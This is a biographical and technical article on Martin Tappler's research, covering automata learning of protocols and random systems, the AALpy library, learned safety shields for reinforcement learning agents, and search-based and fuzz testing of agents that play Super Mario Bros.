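# Martin Tappler: a research career in automata learning and the testing of reinforcement learning agents

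## Career in Graz and Vienna, and the people he works with

Martin Tappler is a computer scientist who tests software that he cannot look inside. He is a postdoctoral researcher at TU Wien, the technical university in Vienna. Before that he was at Graz University of Technology (TU Graz), where he earned his doctorate under Bernhard Aichernig and published from 2015 on. His early papers deal with network protocols and with systems in which timing matters. Since 2021, a growing share of his papers has dealt with reinforcement learning, a way of training software by trial and error, and with finding or preventing unsafe behaviour in the resulting software. On his academic conference profile, Researchr's *Martin Tappler* page, he lists his interests as model-based testing, automata learning and trustworthy AI.

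### The basic ideas

Muškardin's doctoral thesis, *Modelling and Analysis of Machine Learning Systems with Automata Learning* (2024), which Tappler co-supervised, explains the field with a coffee machine. A very simple one might have a coin slot and a button, and pour a coffee when someone has paid two coins and presses the button. The machine is a black-box system to the customer, because she can put coins in and watch what comes out but cannot open the casing and read the program.

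An automaton models such a machine as a finite set of states with arrows between them. This machine needs three states: no coins, one coin and two coins. Each of the first two coins moves it to the next state, and a third changes nothing. The button has no effect until the last state, where it produces a coffee and returns the machine to the start. The model needs states because the same input, such as pressing the button, can have different results depending on what happened before.

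Automata learning builds that model from the machine's observed inputs and outputs. In active learning, the algorithm also chooses new tests to run. Suppose it has tried the button alone, then one coin and the button, and got nothing either time. The smallest model that fits has one state and never gives coffee. The algorithm then looks for a test on which the model and the machine give different outputs. Eventually it tries coin, coin, button and gets a coffee. This counterexample shows that the model needs more states. The sequence "coin, button" gives a coffee after one coin but nothing from the start, so "no coins" and "one coin" must be different states. Pressing the button alone distinguishes "one coin" from "two coins", so the correct model has three states.

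Muškardin describes the procedure as a loop of two kinds of query. An input query runs a sequence of inputs on the system and records the outputs. An equivalence query checks whether the current model matches the system, and returns a counterexample if it does not. Nobody can answer an equivalence query about a real black box with certainty, so in practice a finite batch of tests replaces it. A coffee machine that gave away a free cup on every thousandth press, for example, would pass most batches. Some test methods offer a guarantee, but only if the tester can assume an upper limit on the number of states in the system.

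Passive learning works from existing traces. A trace records the sequence of states or observations, actions and any rewards in one run. A morning's log from the coffee machine is one example. The algorithm arranges the traces as a tree and merges branches that behave alike until a compact model remains. This requires no new tests, but if no customer put in a third coin that morning, the log contains no information about what a third coin does.

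Real machines also fail at random. Suppose that after two coins the button gives a coffee nine times in ten and otherwise keeps the money. A Markov decision process (MDP) can represent this by giving, for every state *s* and action *a*, the probability P(*s′* | *s*, *a*) of moving to each next state *s′*. For each state and action, these probabilities add up to 1. In the state "two coins", the action "button" leads to "coffee served" with probability 0.9 and to "money lost" with probability 0.1. Learning gets harder because a single surprising result no longer proves the model wrong, so the algorithm has to repeat its tests and compare frequencies.

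In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent acts in an environment of this sort, usually without knowing the probabilities, and tries to collect as much reward as it can. If the agent gets ten points for a coffee and loses one for each coin, then after enough attempts it should settle on a policy, the rule by which it picks an action in each state. The sensible policy is coin, coin, button, which earns 0.9 × 10 − 2 = 7 points per round on average. When the agent sees camera images or a car's sensor readings instead of three simple states, the policy is usually a neural network. The agent is then a black box as well, because a tester can run it and watch it but learns little from reading the numbers inside.

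Tappler's earlier work on protocols is relevant to RL. *Model Learning and Model-Based Testing*, a 2018 survey he co-wrote with Aichernig, Mostowski and other colleagues, divides the field into test-based learning, which uses tests to build a model, and learning-based testing, which uses the learned model to find faults. Both approaches also apply to an RL agent and its environment. A model learned from the agent's traces can show which situations are dangerous, and new tests can then target them.

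### Graz

Tappler began at TU Graz's Institute of Software Technology. TU Graz's *Publications of Group Aichernig* lists a paper on mutation testing that he and Bernhard Aichernig wrote for a workshop in Oslo in June 2015. In mutation testing, the tester plants small faults in a model and looks for tests that would expose them. Researchr's *Bernhard Aichernig* page describes Aichernig as a tenured associate professor and an expert in testing and in formal methods, which use mathematics to specify what a system should do and prove that it does so. Aichernig has co-written most of Tappler's papers. The group's list does not include Tappler's dissertation, so the papers are the better guide to his doctoral years.

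Part of that work belonged to a larger project, Dependable Internet of Things, which involved ten senior researchers and their doctoral students. TU Graz funded the project from January 2016 to March 2022, according to the university's *Embedded Architectures & Systems* group. TU Wien describes its aim as making networks of everyday devices as dependable as today's electric power networks. *Learning Timed Automata via Genetic Programming* (2018) credits Tappler's share of the work to this project.

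The setting partly explains his early choice of problems. A connected device often runs closed software, so checking whether it follows a protocol requires sending it messages. Tappler, Aichernig and Roderick Bloem did this in 2017 for MQTT, a messaging protocol for such devices, in *Model-Based Testing IoT Communication via Active Automata Learning*. In October 2019, according to TU Graz's records, Tappler, Aichernig, Bloem and six others received the best paper award of the 31st IFIP conference on testing software and systems. The award was evidently for their joint paper on learning models of hybrid systems, which combine digital control with continuous physical processes.

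In January 2020, TU Graz (2020) announced joint research labs with Silicon Austria Labs (SAL), the first that SAL had opened at an Austrian university. Tappler held a post in one of them, the Dependable Embedded Systems (DES) Lab, which Aichernig has led since it started. Embedded systems are computers built into other products, such as cars and household appliances.

SAL is a research centre outside the universities. Austria's transport and innovation ministry, the provinces of Styria, Carinthia and Upper Austria, and the trade federation of the country's electrical and electronics firms founded it in 2018, according to Silicon Austria Labs. Muškardin, who wrote his thesis in the DES Lab, says he was funded by the "University SAL Labs" initiative, which SAL runs with its partner universities. He also thanks Aichernig and Willibald Krenn, who managed the project, for making fundamental research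 possible.

Aichernig (2020) gave two reasons for the lab. Embedded systems were joining into larger systems, whose complexity required precise abstraction and piece-by-piece verification. They were also becoming adaptive, which made their quality hard to guarantee, and his answer was that "smart embedded systems demand smart development methods". Tappler's publications closely match the second reason. His first papers on shielding came out in 2021, and papers on neural networks and RL agents soon outnumbered the protocol studies.

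### The Graz collaborators

Edi Muškardin is the doctoral student whose work overlaps most with Tappler's. Aichernig was his main supervisor, and Tappler and Ingo Pill of SAL were co-supervisors. His thesis is dated 27 August 2024, and his *Publications* page gives 17 September as the date of his defence. Falk Howar of TU Dortmund was the external examiner. The thesis begins with AALpy, a software library for automata learning. It then covers extracting automata from recurrent neural networks, which read a sequence one item at a time and keep a running memory of it, and ends with several combinations of automata learning and RL. Each of the seven research chapters corresponds to a paper that Tappler co-authored. Muškardin writes in his acknowledgements that Tappler "has affected all aspects of my work".

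Muškardin's page also lists a win in the 2023 TAYSIR competition, in which entrants had to extract simple models from trained neural networks. He, Tappler and Aichernig published their method for recurrent networks and transformers the same year, according to the computer science bibliography dblp. The method treats the network as a black box and learns from tests alone.

Andrea Pferscher also took her doctorate with Aichernig. In *Automata Learning for Security Testing and Analysis in Networked Environments*, Pferscher (2023) applied model learning to the security of connected devices. She worked with Tappler on AALpy, on learning models of timed systems, and later on training and repairing RL policies with data from fuzz testing (testing with many varied inputs).

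Bettina Könighofer and Roderick Bloem, both of TU Graz, brought shielding to their work with Tappler. A shield blocks or replaces an agent's action when a model of the environment indicates that the action is too likely to break a safety rule. Many environments have no such model, but automata learning can supply one, and in 2022 Tappler, Könighofer, Bloem and others published a method for learning shields from the agent's experience. Könighofer also worked with Tappler on the tests of RL agents that play *Super Mario Bros.*, and has remained a co-author since he left Graz.

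Kim Guldstrand Larsen and Florian Lorber have a background in timed systems, where a model has to capture when something happens as well as what happens. Both worked with Tappler on a 2019 paper about learning timed automata from tests. Larsen's other papers with Tappler, according to dblp's *Martin Tappler* listing, are on learning MDPs with an extension of L*, a classic active learning algorithm, and on the learned shields. Lorber had been publishing with Aichernig since 2012, before Tappler's first paper, and was later a colleague of Muškardin's at SAL. He and Tappler have continued to work on timed automata, most recently in 2025.

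### Vienna

Tappler had moved from Graz to Vienna by late August 2024, but the exact date is unclear. When Tappler, Pferscher and colleagues presented *Learning and Repair of Deep Reinforcement Learning Policies from Fuzz-Testing Data* at ICSE, a large software engineering conference, on 17 April 2024, the programme listed him under TU Graz and SAL, as does an older copy of his Researchr profile. The title page of Muškardin's thesis, from late August, lists him under the Institute of Computer Engineering at TU Wien. He may have left Graz before April, since conference programmes often carry the affiliation an author gave when submitting the paper.

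TU Wien Informatics lists him as a postdoctoral researcher in the Cyber-Physical Systems unit, in a listing that includes the summer semester of 2026. He is also a substitute member of the curriculum commissions for informatics and for computer engineering. The unit, headed by Radu Grosu, succeeded Hermann Kopetz's real-time systems group in 2012. Cyber-physical systems are networks of embedded computers that interact with the physical world. According to TU Wien's *Research Unit Cyber-Physical Systems* page, the unit mainly studies how to specify, design, analyse and control such systems when time, space, energy and uncertainty all play a part. He had already spent years learning timed and random models, so this was not a large change of field.

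Most of his Vienna papers belong to TAIGER, a project that runs from 2023 to 2027. The Vienna Science and Technology Fund appears to pay for it, since the only entry with those dates in the unit's project list gives the fund as its source. One of the papers presents a method for testing an agent at the decisions that matter most. Another, LEGIBLE, uses rules to evaluate and improve a trained policy. A third, on teaching ethical norms to RL agents while they run, also belongs to BILAI, a project that runs from 2024 to 2029.

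His closest colleagues on the rule-based work are Ezio Bartocci and Ignacio D. Lopez-Miguel, who co-wrote LEGIBLE and the paper on ethical norms. Bartocci publishes widely on monitoring cyber-physical systems and on programs that involve chance. Lopez-Miguel wrote a 2024 student paper for TAIGER on enforcing safety while a system runs, and has also written on the formal verification of industrial controllers, including a safety-critical case from the research centres CERN and GSI. Their background fits the shift in Tappler's own work. In Graz he mainly studied how to obtain a model of an unknown system, and in Vienna he works more on rules that people can read and that can correct an agent's choices.

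Tappler has kept his connections in Graz. TAIGER's publications include work by Bloem and Könighofer, and he published with Aichernig's group in 2024 and 2025. In 2024 he was programme chair of A-MOST, a workshop on model-based testing then in its twentieth year, and he chaired it again in 2025 with Lorber and Cristina Seceleanu. His statements on AI safety are in his research papers and concern particular agents and rules, and the tests that he and his co-authors ran on them.

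## Learning models of protocols and random systems

Much of Tappler's doctoral research starts from L*, an algorithm that Dana Angluin published in 1987. He first used similar methods on network protocols. These methods work as long as a system always gives the same outputs to the same inputs. Many systems do not, and his later papers deal with systems that behave randomly or depend on time.

### How L* works

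Angluin designed L* for automata that accept or reject strings, so its original queries have yes-or-no answers. Later versions learn Mealy machines, which produce one output for every input and suit protocols better. Their output queries are the same as the input queries in the coffee machine example, and the learner resets the system before each one.

An invented server, for example, has two inputs, *connect* and *send*. When there is no connection, *connect* opens one and produces the output "accepted", while *send* produces "ignored". During a connection, *send* produces "delivered". A second *connect* is an error, and the server ends the connection with the output "closed". The learner knows the two inputs but not these rules.

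L* collects the answers in an observation table. Each row stands for a history, meaning the inputs since the last reset, and each column for an input to try next. The table starts with rows for the empty history and the two one-input histories, "connect" and "send". The row for "send" matches the row for the empty history, so L* treats them as one state. The row for "connect" is different, so it must belong to a new state. L* then extends "connect" by one more input to check whether that leads to another new state.

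| Inputs so far | Output of *connect* | Output of *send* |
|---|---|---|
| none | accepted | ignored |
| send | accepted | ignored |
| connect | closed | delivered |
| connect, connect | accepted | ignored |
| connect, send | closed | delivered |

Both new rows match earlier ones, so L* can now build a hypothesis, its current best model, with one state for each distinct row. The longer histories determine the transitions between states. For example, "connect, connect" has the same row as the empty history, so a second *connect* leads back to the start. The equivalence query finds no counterexample, so learning ends.

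Suppose that the server also closes a connection at the sixth message. The ten entries in the table stay the same, so L* arrives at the same two-state model, which is now wrong. The equivalence query returns *connect* followed by six *send*s as a counterexample, and L* adds the beginnings of this sequence as rows. The row for a connection with five messages differs from the row for a fresh connection, because the next *send* closes the connection with five messages. The row for four messages still matches the row for a fresh connection, but one more *send* leads to a different row, so L* adds a column for two consecutive *send*s. It continues like this until the model has the seven states it needs.

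Angluin assumed a teacher who can answer equivalence queries, but a learner working with a real server has to approximate them with a batch of tests. The 2018 survey by Aichernig and colleagues reviews ways to choose these tests. Some, such as the W-method, assume a maximum number of states, and the number of tests the W-method needs grows exponentially with the number of states the hypothesis might be missing. Random testing takes less effort but can miss states that random inputs seldom reach. In the survey's example, seven random inputs after a reset hit the counterexample once in 128 attempts. Aichernig and Tappler developed a method that combines random inputs with direct routes to chosen parts of the hypothesis, and selects tests using small deliberate changes to the hypothesis.

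The survey also explains why learning and testing are closely related. A test suite thorough enough to check a system against a model contains enough information to learn that model, and the tests from a learning run can serve as a test suite. According to the survey, methods for stating how confident one should be in a learned model were mostly lacking.

### Five MQTT brokers

In 2017 Tappler, Aichernig and Bloem tried this on MQTT, a protocol in which devices communicate through a server called a broker. A client publishes a message under a topic, and the broker forwards it to all clients subscribed to that topic. The researchers learned models of five brokers: Apache ActiveMQ, emqttd, HBMQTT, Mosquitto and VerneMQ.

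A broker accepts too many packets for L* or related algorithms to try them all. The researchers therefore wrote seven mappers, programs that translate a few abstract inputs into real packets and the replies into abstract outputs. The simplest mapper has one client and seven inputs for basic actions such as subscribing and publishing. Another has two clients and nine inputs, and covers "will" messages, which a broker publishes for a client that disappears without disconnecting properly.

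The researchers had no correct model to test against, so they compared the learned models in pairs. A program steps through two models together and lists the input sequences on which their outputs differ. *Model-Based Testing IoT Communication via Active Automata Learning* calls these sequences suspicious, since a difference alone does not show which broker is wrong, and the standard may allow both behaviours. The researchers repeated each sequence on the two real brokers, in case a learned model was wrong, and then consulted the standard.

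When a client sent a second connection request, Mosquitto closed the connection, as the standard requires, but HBMQTT ignored the request. Another difference took five steps to reach and involved a client subscribing twice to a topic for which the broker had stored a will message. The standard requires the broker to send the stored message again after the second subscription, which Mosquitto did but emqttd and ActiveMQ did not.

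The study found 18 faults in four of the five brokers and none in Mosquitto. Other users had already reported four of these faults. The researchers reported the rest, which the developers had fixed or were still reviewing when the paper came out. One of the 18 involved some judgement. None of the brokers strictly followed one part of the standard, but the researchers counted this as a fault only in the broker whose behaviour would surprise users.

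The comparison cannot reveal a fault that all five brokers share, or one that the mappers hide. For instance, the mappers sorted incoming messages alphabetically because their order varied, which also hid violations of the standard's ordering rules. The researchers left out MQTT's ping function because it depends on time. They also had to sort through many suspicious sequences that came from the same fault. Comparing the simplest models of HBMQTT and Mosquitto gave 7 such sequences, or 24 with a deeper search, all caused by two faults.

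Learning was slow even though the models were small. After every input, the learner had to wait for replies that might not come, for up to 300 milliseconds per client with the slowest brokers. Learning an 18-state model of ActiveMQ took more than 110 minutes. Random testing also failed to reveal that two models were wrong, and the researchers noticed only when they compared them with the models of other brokers.

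The most basic limit was non-determinism. Three of the 35 learning runs failed because a broker gave different outputs to the same inputs. The researchers also had to drop other brokers because they behaved inconsistently even with the simplest mapper.

### When the same input gives different outputs

Each cell in the L* table holds one output. If a coffee machine keeps the money one time in ten, the cell holds whichever result came first, and a later query can contradict it. LearnLib, the Java library that Tappler used for the MQTT study, stops with an error when this happens. One remedy is to store every output seen so far, but then the tester never knows whether all the outputs have been seen, and the model does not distinguish common outputs from rare ones.

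The alternative is to learn the probabilities as well. _L*-Based Learning of Markov Decision Processes (Extended Version)_ (Tappler, Aichernig and colleagues, 2019) extends L* to MDPs. The method assumes that the current state, the input and the observed output together determine the next state. The paper first describes an ideal version, in which a teacher gives the exact probability of each output. In the practical version, each cell of the observation table holds counts, such as 90 coffees and 10 losses.

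Counts from two histories will almost never agree exactly, even if both lead to the same state. The method therefore needs a statistical test. Suppose that an output followed the first history in a share *p*₁ of *n*₁ observations, and the second in a share *p*₂ of *n*₂. The method treats the histories as different if, for any output,

|*p*₁ − *p*₂| > (√(1/*n*₁) + √(1/*n*₂)) · √(½ ln(2/α)).

This is a Hoeffding bound, a limit on how far an observed frequency is likely to stray from the true probability. α sets the tolerated risk of error. With α = 0.05, the shares have to differ by more than 0.27 if there are 100 observations of each history, and by more than 0.027 if there are 10,000. Distinguishing a machine that serves coffee nine times in ten from one that serves it eight times in ten takes roughly 740 observations of each. The method also counts two histories as different if it has enough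 data on both and one has produced an output that the other never has.

Each round of learning groups similar histories into states and builds a hypothesis. Where data are scarce, the transition leads to a special "chaos" state, which marks a gap in the model. The method then looks for counterexamples by running new tests and by checking the hypothesis against all the traces so far. It also repeats rarely seen histories to improve the counts. It normally stops when the chaos state cannot be reached and nearly every history fits only one state.

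Tappler and colleagues proved that the method converges with probability one. As the number of samples grows, the model eventually has the same states and arrows as the smallest correct MDP, and its estimated probabilities approach the true ones. The theorem does not give the number of samples needed, and it applies only to a simplified version of the method, with purely random test inputs and an α that shrinks as data accumulate. The experiments used a fixed α of 0.05, which worked better in practice, so the guarantee does not strictly apply to them.

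The experiments compared the method with IOALERGIA, a passive learner by Mao and colleagues. Its tree of traces also records how often each branch occurs. According to *Extending AALpy with Passive Learning* (von Berg and Aichernig, 2025), the algorithm keeps a set of states already found to be distinct, starting with the root, and compares their direct successors with them. The comparison also uses a Hoeffding bound and covers the futures the two nodes share. If a successor is compatible with an existing state, IOALERGIA merges them. Otherwise, the successor becomes a new state. At the end, the algorithm converts the counts into probabilities.

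Both learners received about the same amount of data from simulated systems whose true models were known. Two of the systems were grid worlds, in which a robot may slip on difficult terrain. The others were a slot machine and a protocol in which two processes toss coins to reach agreement. The distance in the table measures how differently a learned model and the true one behave, with later steps counting less, and is zero if they behave identically.

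| System | True states | States, L* method | States, IOALERGIA | Distance, L* method | Distance, IOALERGIA |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First grid world | 35 | 35 | 21 | 0.144 | 0.524 |
| Second grid world | 72 | 72 | 31 | 0.112 | 0.576 |
| Coin protocol | 272 | 163 | 94 | 0.114 | 0.448 |
| Slot machine | 109 | 109 | 97 | 0.049 | 0.252 |

IOALERGIA merged too many states in every case, which can make a model useless for prediction. In the first grid world, the robot's best chance of reaching the goal within 11 steps is 0.962. The L* model gives 0.965 and the IOALERGIA model 0.231. To check whether L* did better only because it had collected better traces, the researchers ran IOALERGIA on those traces, and it did worse than on random ones.

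Both methods missed a possible failure in the coin protocol. The two processes can finish with different coin values, and the highest possible probability of one such outcome is 0.107. In both learned models, that probability is zero, because learning never reached many of the rarer states. Anyone who used such a model to check safety would wrongly conclude that the failure could not happen.

The better accuracy also took far more computing time. Learning the slot machine model took 7.5 million traces and about five hours, while IOALERGIA took less than nine minutes. Tappler and colleagues argue that this difference matters little in practice, because running the tests on a real system would take much longer. Such long test times are themselves a problem, since a query to ActiveMQ took about 2.5 seconds in the larger MQTT experiment, and at that rate the 390,000 traces for the first grid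 world would take eleven days. Passive learning remains attractive when traces already exist, as they do after an RL agent has been trained. Learned MDPs later became the basis for shields.

### Timed automata

MQTT's ping function had shown the need for models that include time. A timed automaton has clocks that run while it waits in a state, and an arrow can require a clock to have reached a certain value, so that a train, for example, approaches a crossing at least five time units after it starts. *Learning Timed Automata via Genetic Programming* finds such models by a process similar to breeding. It starts with hundreds or thousands of random two-state automata and scores each on how well it reproduces the recorded traces, with a small penalty for size. It then changes or combines the better ones and repeats. A second population works only on the traces that the best automaton gets wrong.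 Tappler, Aichernig, Larsen and Lorber tested this on 44 simulated systems with up to 26 states. They found a model that fitted all the training traces for every system, though two systems needed adjusted settings, and no model failed on more than 8 of 4,000 new traces. The runs took between three minutes and 18.3 hours. *Timed Automata Learning via SMT Solving*, by Tappler, Aichernig and Lorber, instead uses solvers that search for values satisfying a set of logical constraints. *Mutating Skeletons*, a 2025 paper by Wallner, Aichernig and colleagues including Tappler, returns to genetic programming and adds domain knowledge. The user supplies a skeleton, a rough automaton without timing that may be incomplete or wrong, and the search adds the clocks and time limits. This makes learning faster, and a skeleton is often easy to obtain.

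### AALpy

By 2021 the Graz group had enough learning algorithms to put into a shared tool. *AALpy*, by Muškardin, Aichernig, Pill, Pferscher and Tappler, presented an open-source Python library for active automata learning. Unlike LearnLib, which concentrates on deterministic systems, AALpy also learns models of non-deterministic and random ones. The authors paid special attention to the tests that replace equivalence queries. In the MQTT study, such tests had failed to detect wrong models.

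PyPI's *AALpy* page describes an early release that offered only active learning. Later versions added RPNI, a passive learning algorithm for deterministic systems, and pushdown automata, which can track nested structures such as matching brackets. PyPI's *An active automata learning library* page lists 13 ways of testing a hypothesis for deterministic systems alone. Researchers have used AALpy on communication protocols, neural networks and RL agents, among other things.

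Benjamin von Berg and Aichernig developed the 2025 extension for passive learning without Tappler. It provides a general framework for merging states, so to create a new algorithm, a user mainly has to define when two states are compatible and which merges to prefer. This flexibility makes it slower. It took about seven times as long as LearnLib to run RPNI on data from a well-known learning competition.

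von Berg and Aichernig also tried several algorithms on a simulated car alarm that sometimes fails to register a closing door. They used only 200 short traces. IOALERGIA again merged too much and ended up one state short. They then added a rule based on domain knowledge, which prevents the algorithm from merging two states if the doors or the lock are in different positions. The resulting model had a single mistake, but it was an awkward one for a tester: it merged the state in which the alarm is faulty with the one in which it works.

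## Preventing and finding unsafe behaviour in trained agents

A program can use a learned MDP to predict where an action may lead and stop an agent before it does something dangerous. In *Automata Learning meets Shielding*, Tappler, Pranger and colleagues (2022) tried this with agents that were still learning. They wanted protection that works while the agent is running, because systems that rely on machine learning are becoming more autonomous and are too complex to prove correct or to test on every possible input. They add that an agent learning by trial and error has to do unsafe things to learn that they are unsafe.

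In *Search-Based Testing of Reinforcement Learning*, Tappler, Cano Córdoba and colleagues (2022) looked for faults in agents after training. They write that safety concerns keep learned controllers from being widely used in critical applications, and that broad acceptance requires a reliable way to evaluate them. They chose testing because methods for verifying neural networks could not yet handle networks of industrial size, and because shields usually need a complete and accurate model of the environment, which often does not exist.

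### How a shield works

In 2018, Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues introduced shields to RL in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding*. Their shields enforce rules written in temporal logic, a notation for statements about what may happen over time, such as "the robot never enters a pit". A shield can guarantee that the agent never breaks such a rule if the model is complete and nothing in the environment is random, but not if the robot may slip. Jansen, Könighofer and colleagues therefore used MDPs in *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Probabilistic Shields* (2018), and their shields limit the risk over a fixed number of future steps. The learned-shield study uses their construction.

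For each state *s* and action *a*, a program computes a safety value, val(*s*, *a*). This is the highest possible probability of staying safe for the next *h* steps if the agent takes that action now and makes the safest choices afterwards. The shield blocks the action if

val(*s*, *a*) < λ · max val(*s*, *a′*),

where the maximum covers all actions available in the state, and the designer sets λ between 0 and 1. Suppose that a robot stands on a slippery tile beside a pit, that its safest move has a value of 0.90, and that λ is 0.95. The cut-off is then 0.95 × 0.90 = 0.855. A move with a value of 0.87 remains available, while the shield blocks one with a value of 0.84.

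Because the cut-off depends on the best available action, the agent always has at least one move left, but the shield can permit a very dangerous one. If the safest move had a value of only 0.40, the robot could still choose a move with a value of 0.38 and take a 62% risk of falling. Safety therefore depends heavily on whether the shield looks far enough ahead to keep the agent out of such positions.

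Some shields replace an unsafe action after the agent chooses it. Tappler and colleagues preferred to remove unsafe actions before the agent chooses, because this leaves the agent as much freedom as possible to explore.

### Learning the model for the shield

The learned-shield method works in rounds. At first the shield allows every action. The agent trains, and a program records each episode, or attempt at the task, as a trace. The program then reduces every state in the traces to the information that matters for safety, and the passive learner IOALERGIA turns the reduced traces into an MDP. The program computes a new shield from this MDP, and the agent resumes exploring with that shield. Every round adds traces, so the next MDP should be more accurate.

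The researchers tested the method in 24 slippery gridworlds, where an agent moves one tile at a time towards a goal. Falling into a pit is a safety violation that ends the episode, and the agent loses 100 points. It gains 100 points for reaching the goal and loses half a point for each step. The agent knows its coordinates, but the reduced traces contain only the terrain type and the directions of any adjacent pits. The shields used a lookahead of two steps, with λ at 0.95. Training lasted 30 rounds of 1,000 episodes, and the researchers repeated each experiment 30 times.

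The gridworlds had three layouts, each in eight sizes. In the zigzag worlds, the straight route to the goal crossed slippery tiles beside pits. The shield made almost no difference in the three smallest zigzag worlds. In the fourth smallest, shielded agents began to reach the goal after about 7,000 episodes, and unshielded agents took about twice as long. In the two largest, unshielded agents did not reach the goal consistently even after 30,000 episodes. Similarly, in the worlds with walls, the shield clearly helped only in the five larger sizes. In the largest, shielded agents needed about 18,000 episodes to learn a policy that consistently reached the goal in all 30 repetitions, and unshielded agents did not learn one within 30,000.

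In the third layout, the agent can take slippery shortcuts past pits. The shield hardly affected reward or the number of falls there, whatever the size of the world. The researchers suggest that the agents found safe paths without help because the pits lay further from the best route. They conclude that shielded agents learn faster "in most cases". But the shield hardly mattered in 14 of the 24 worlds, counting the eight with shortcuts and the six small ones in the other layouts.

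The size of the learned MDPs may partly explain this pattern. In the wall worlds, the shield helped only where the MDP had fewer states than the world had tiles, and it helped more as the gap grew. In the small worlds, the MDP had slightly more states than the world had tiles. Different tiles can give the same reduced observation, and the learner then needs extra states to distinguish them by what happened before. The shield probably helped in large worlds because the agent has to learn about each tile separately, while in a compact MDP the experience from one pit carries over to similar places elsewhere.

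The method cannot prevent the first accidents, because it learns about danger from past violations. At the start of training in the fourth zigzag world, agents fell into a pit in almost every episode, with or without the method. Thousands of falls are acceptable in a simulation but not with a real vehicle. A person also has to choose the reduction. If the reduction left out the terrain, for example, a dry tile and a slippery tile beside the same pit would give the same observation, and the shield could misjudge both.

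The method must also handle actions that the agent has never tried in a given state. During training, it assumes that such an action changes nothing and is therefore harmless, because treating untried actions as unsafe would block them all and stop the agent from exploring. For the final shield, which stays in place after training, the researchers propose treating untried actions as violations.

In *Shields for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025), a review of the field, Könighofer, Bloem and colleagues describe shielding as a method that ensures provable safety. The proof depends on the model being accurate, and the models IOALERGIA learns can be wrong. In the largest zigzag world, the number of falls at the end of training still varied widely between repetitions. The researchers suspect that some of the learned MDPs lacked safety-relevant information, and they acknowledge that learned shields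 cannot enforce absolute safety.

### Testing agents that play *Super Mario Bros.*

The search-based tests need only an environment that a program can run and restart, not a model of it. The researchers used *Super Mario Bros.*, in which the player runs and jumps through a level and can lose a life by falling into a pit. They first had to find situations where an agent might fail.

For this they used a depth-first search, which follows one line of play until Mario dies, then returns to the last point with an untried action and continues from there. The search stops when Mario reaches the end of the level, and the successful line of play becomes the reference trace. This trace may be clumsy, but it shows that the level can be completed.

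The points the search had to return to are also useful because they are boundary states, where safety is still possible but one action can make a violation unavoidable. For example, if Mario is running towards a pit, he can still jump to safety at the edge, but one step later he is falling and no button helps. The search identifies these states as a by-product, since it has tried the fatal branches before finding a way past them.

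Since the outcome of an action can vary, the search repeats each action. If the rarest outcome has probability *p*, the number of repetitions for a confidence level *c* is

log(1 − *c*) / log(1 − *p*).

If an outcome has a probability of 0.1, the probability of not observing it in *n* attempts is 0.9ⁿ. For 90% confidence of observing it, this has to fall to 0.1, which takes 22 attempts. The paper presents this as the confidence of observing every possible next state, but the calculation covers only one outcome of one action. A long search will probably still miss some rare outcomes, and the tester has to know or guess the outcome's probability in advance.

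A safety test replays the reference trace up to a chosen point and then gives the agent control for 40 steps. The agent fails if Mario loses a life in that time. The simple test suite has one test for each boundary state. The interval suite adds starting points shortly before and after each boundary state, much as software testers check values on either side of a limit. All these points lie on the reference trace, so a safe continuation exists from each one. Another suite goes back *k* steps from each boundary state and tries every sequence of *k* actions before the agent takes over. With two possible actions and *k* = 2, this gives four tests per boundary state.

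The agents were neural networks built from a public tutorial, and they differed in the moves they could make. After 80,000 training episodes, the safest agent, which could only run fast and jump to the right, failed about 10% of the time on the simple suite. The least safe agent, which could also run slowly and press up and down, failed about 38% of the time. Every suite exposed failures in every agent, and the interval suite exposed some that the simple suite had missed. The researchers held that a safe agent should avoid violations in any situation, which is a stricter standard than safety in ordinary play. A test may put an agent in a position it would never reach by itself, so these percentages do not measure how often it fails in ordinary play.

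They also checked whether high reward implies safety. Across all the agents, suites and four stages of training, the correlation between failure rate and average reward was -0.7. Agents that earned more tended to fail less often, but among those with only 20,000 episodes of training, the safest earned the least. The researchers suspected that the penalty for losing a life, 25 points against a maximum of 5 for progress in one step, was too weak for the least safe agent. They tried rewarding progress less often, so that the penalty would count for more. This made the agents less safe in all but one comparison, possibly because they had learned the game less well.

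To test performance, the researchers used fuzz testing. A program takes the actions of the reference trace and inserts, removes or changes some of them at random, or joins parts of two sequences. It favours sequences that earn high rewards or reach new states. After 50 generations of 50 sequences, it has produced a varied set of fuzz traces. Each test replays the beginning of one trace, lets the agent continue from there, and compares the agent's reward with that of the trace. When the agents took over early in the level, only the fully trained run-and-jump agent earned more reward than the fuzz traces. Producing the traces took a few hours on a laptop, while training the agents had taken several days on a computing cluster.

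The boundary states all lie along one reference trace, so the safety tests can miss dangers on other routes. Tappler's later work in Vienna instead selects states by how much the agent's decision in each state matters.

### Repairing a policy with fuzz traces

In their 2024 ICSE paper, Tappler and colleagues used fuzz traces to train agents as well as to test them, replacing the human expert demonstrations that such training usually relies on. The agent learned first from the fuzz traces, then from a mixture of these and its own experience. This worked well on the second and third levels of *Super Mario Bros.*, where an ordinary agent with the same budget of 20,000 episodes made hardly any progress. On the easier first and fourth levels, the difference was small. One of the researchers recorded 50 successful games on each level, and agents trained on these human demonstrations did somewhat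 better.

To repair an agent that has failed tests, the method collects the parts of the fuzz traces that pass safely near where it failed and retrains the agent on them. Their share of the training data rises gradually from zero to a half so that the policy does not change abruptly. In a gridworld with lava, the paper reports that the share of failing tests fell from 0.16 to 0.0062. The first figure is probably a misprint for 0.016, because the scale of the accompanying chart ends at 0.03. The reduction would then be about 60%, rather than 96%.

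The Mario experiments show that a repair can have side effects. On the fourth level, the first round fixed most of the original failures but caused new ones elsewhere, and the agent became less safe overall. A second round removed most of the new failures. On the third level, the repaired agents passed nearly all the tests after one round but earned little reward, because they failed at a point that no test covered. Another 15,000 episodes of ordinary training did not improve safety on the third level and reduced it on the fourth.

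### Judging the tests

Passing a test suite means little if the suite is not thorough, and how to measure thoroughness for RL agents is an open question. One proposed measure is neuron coverage, the share of a network's neurons that the tests activate. Tappler and Lorber (2024) examined it in *Bridging the Gap Between Models in RL*, using an agent that plays *Super Mario Bros.* They learned an MDP, used it to select tests in different ways, and compared the resulting suites. Better-selected suites exposed more failures but did not necessarily have high neuron coverage. This is encouraging for black-box testing, where the tester cannot see the neurons, though the evidence comes from a single game.

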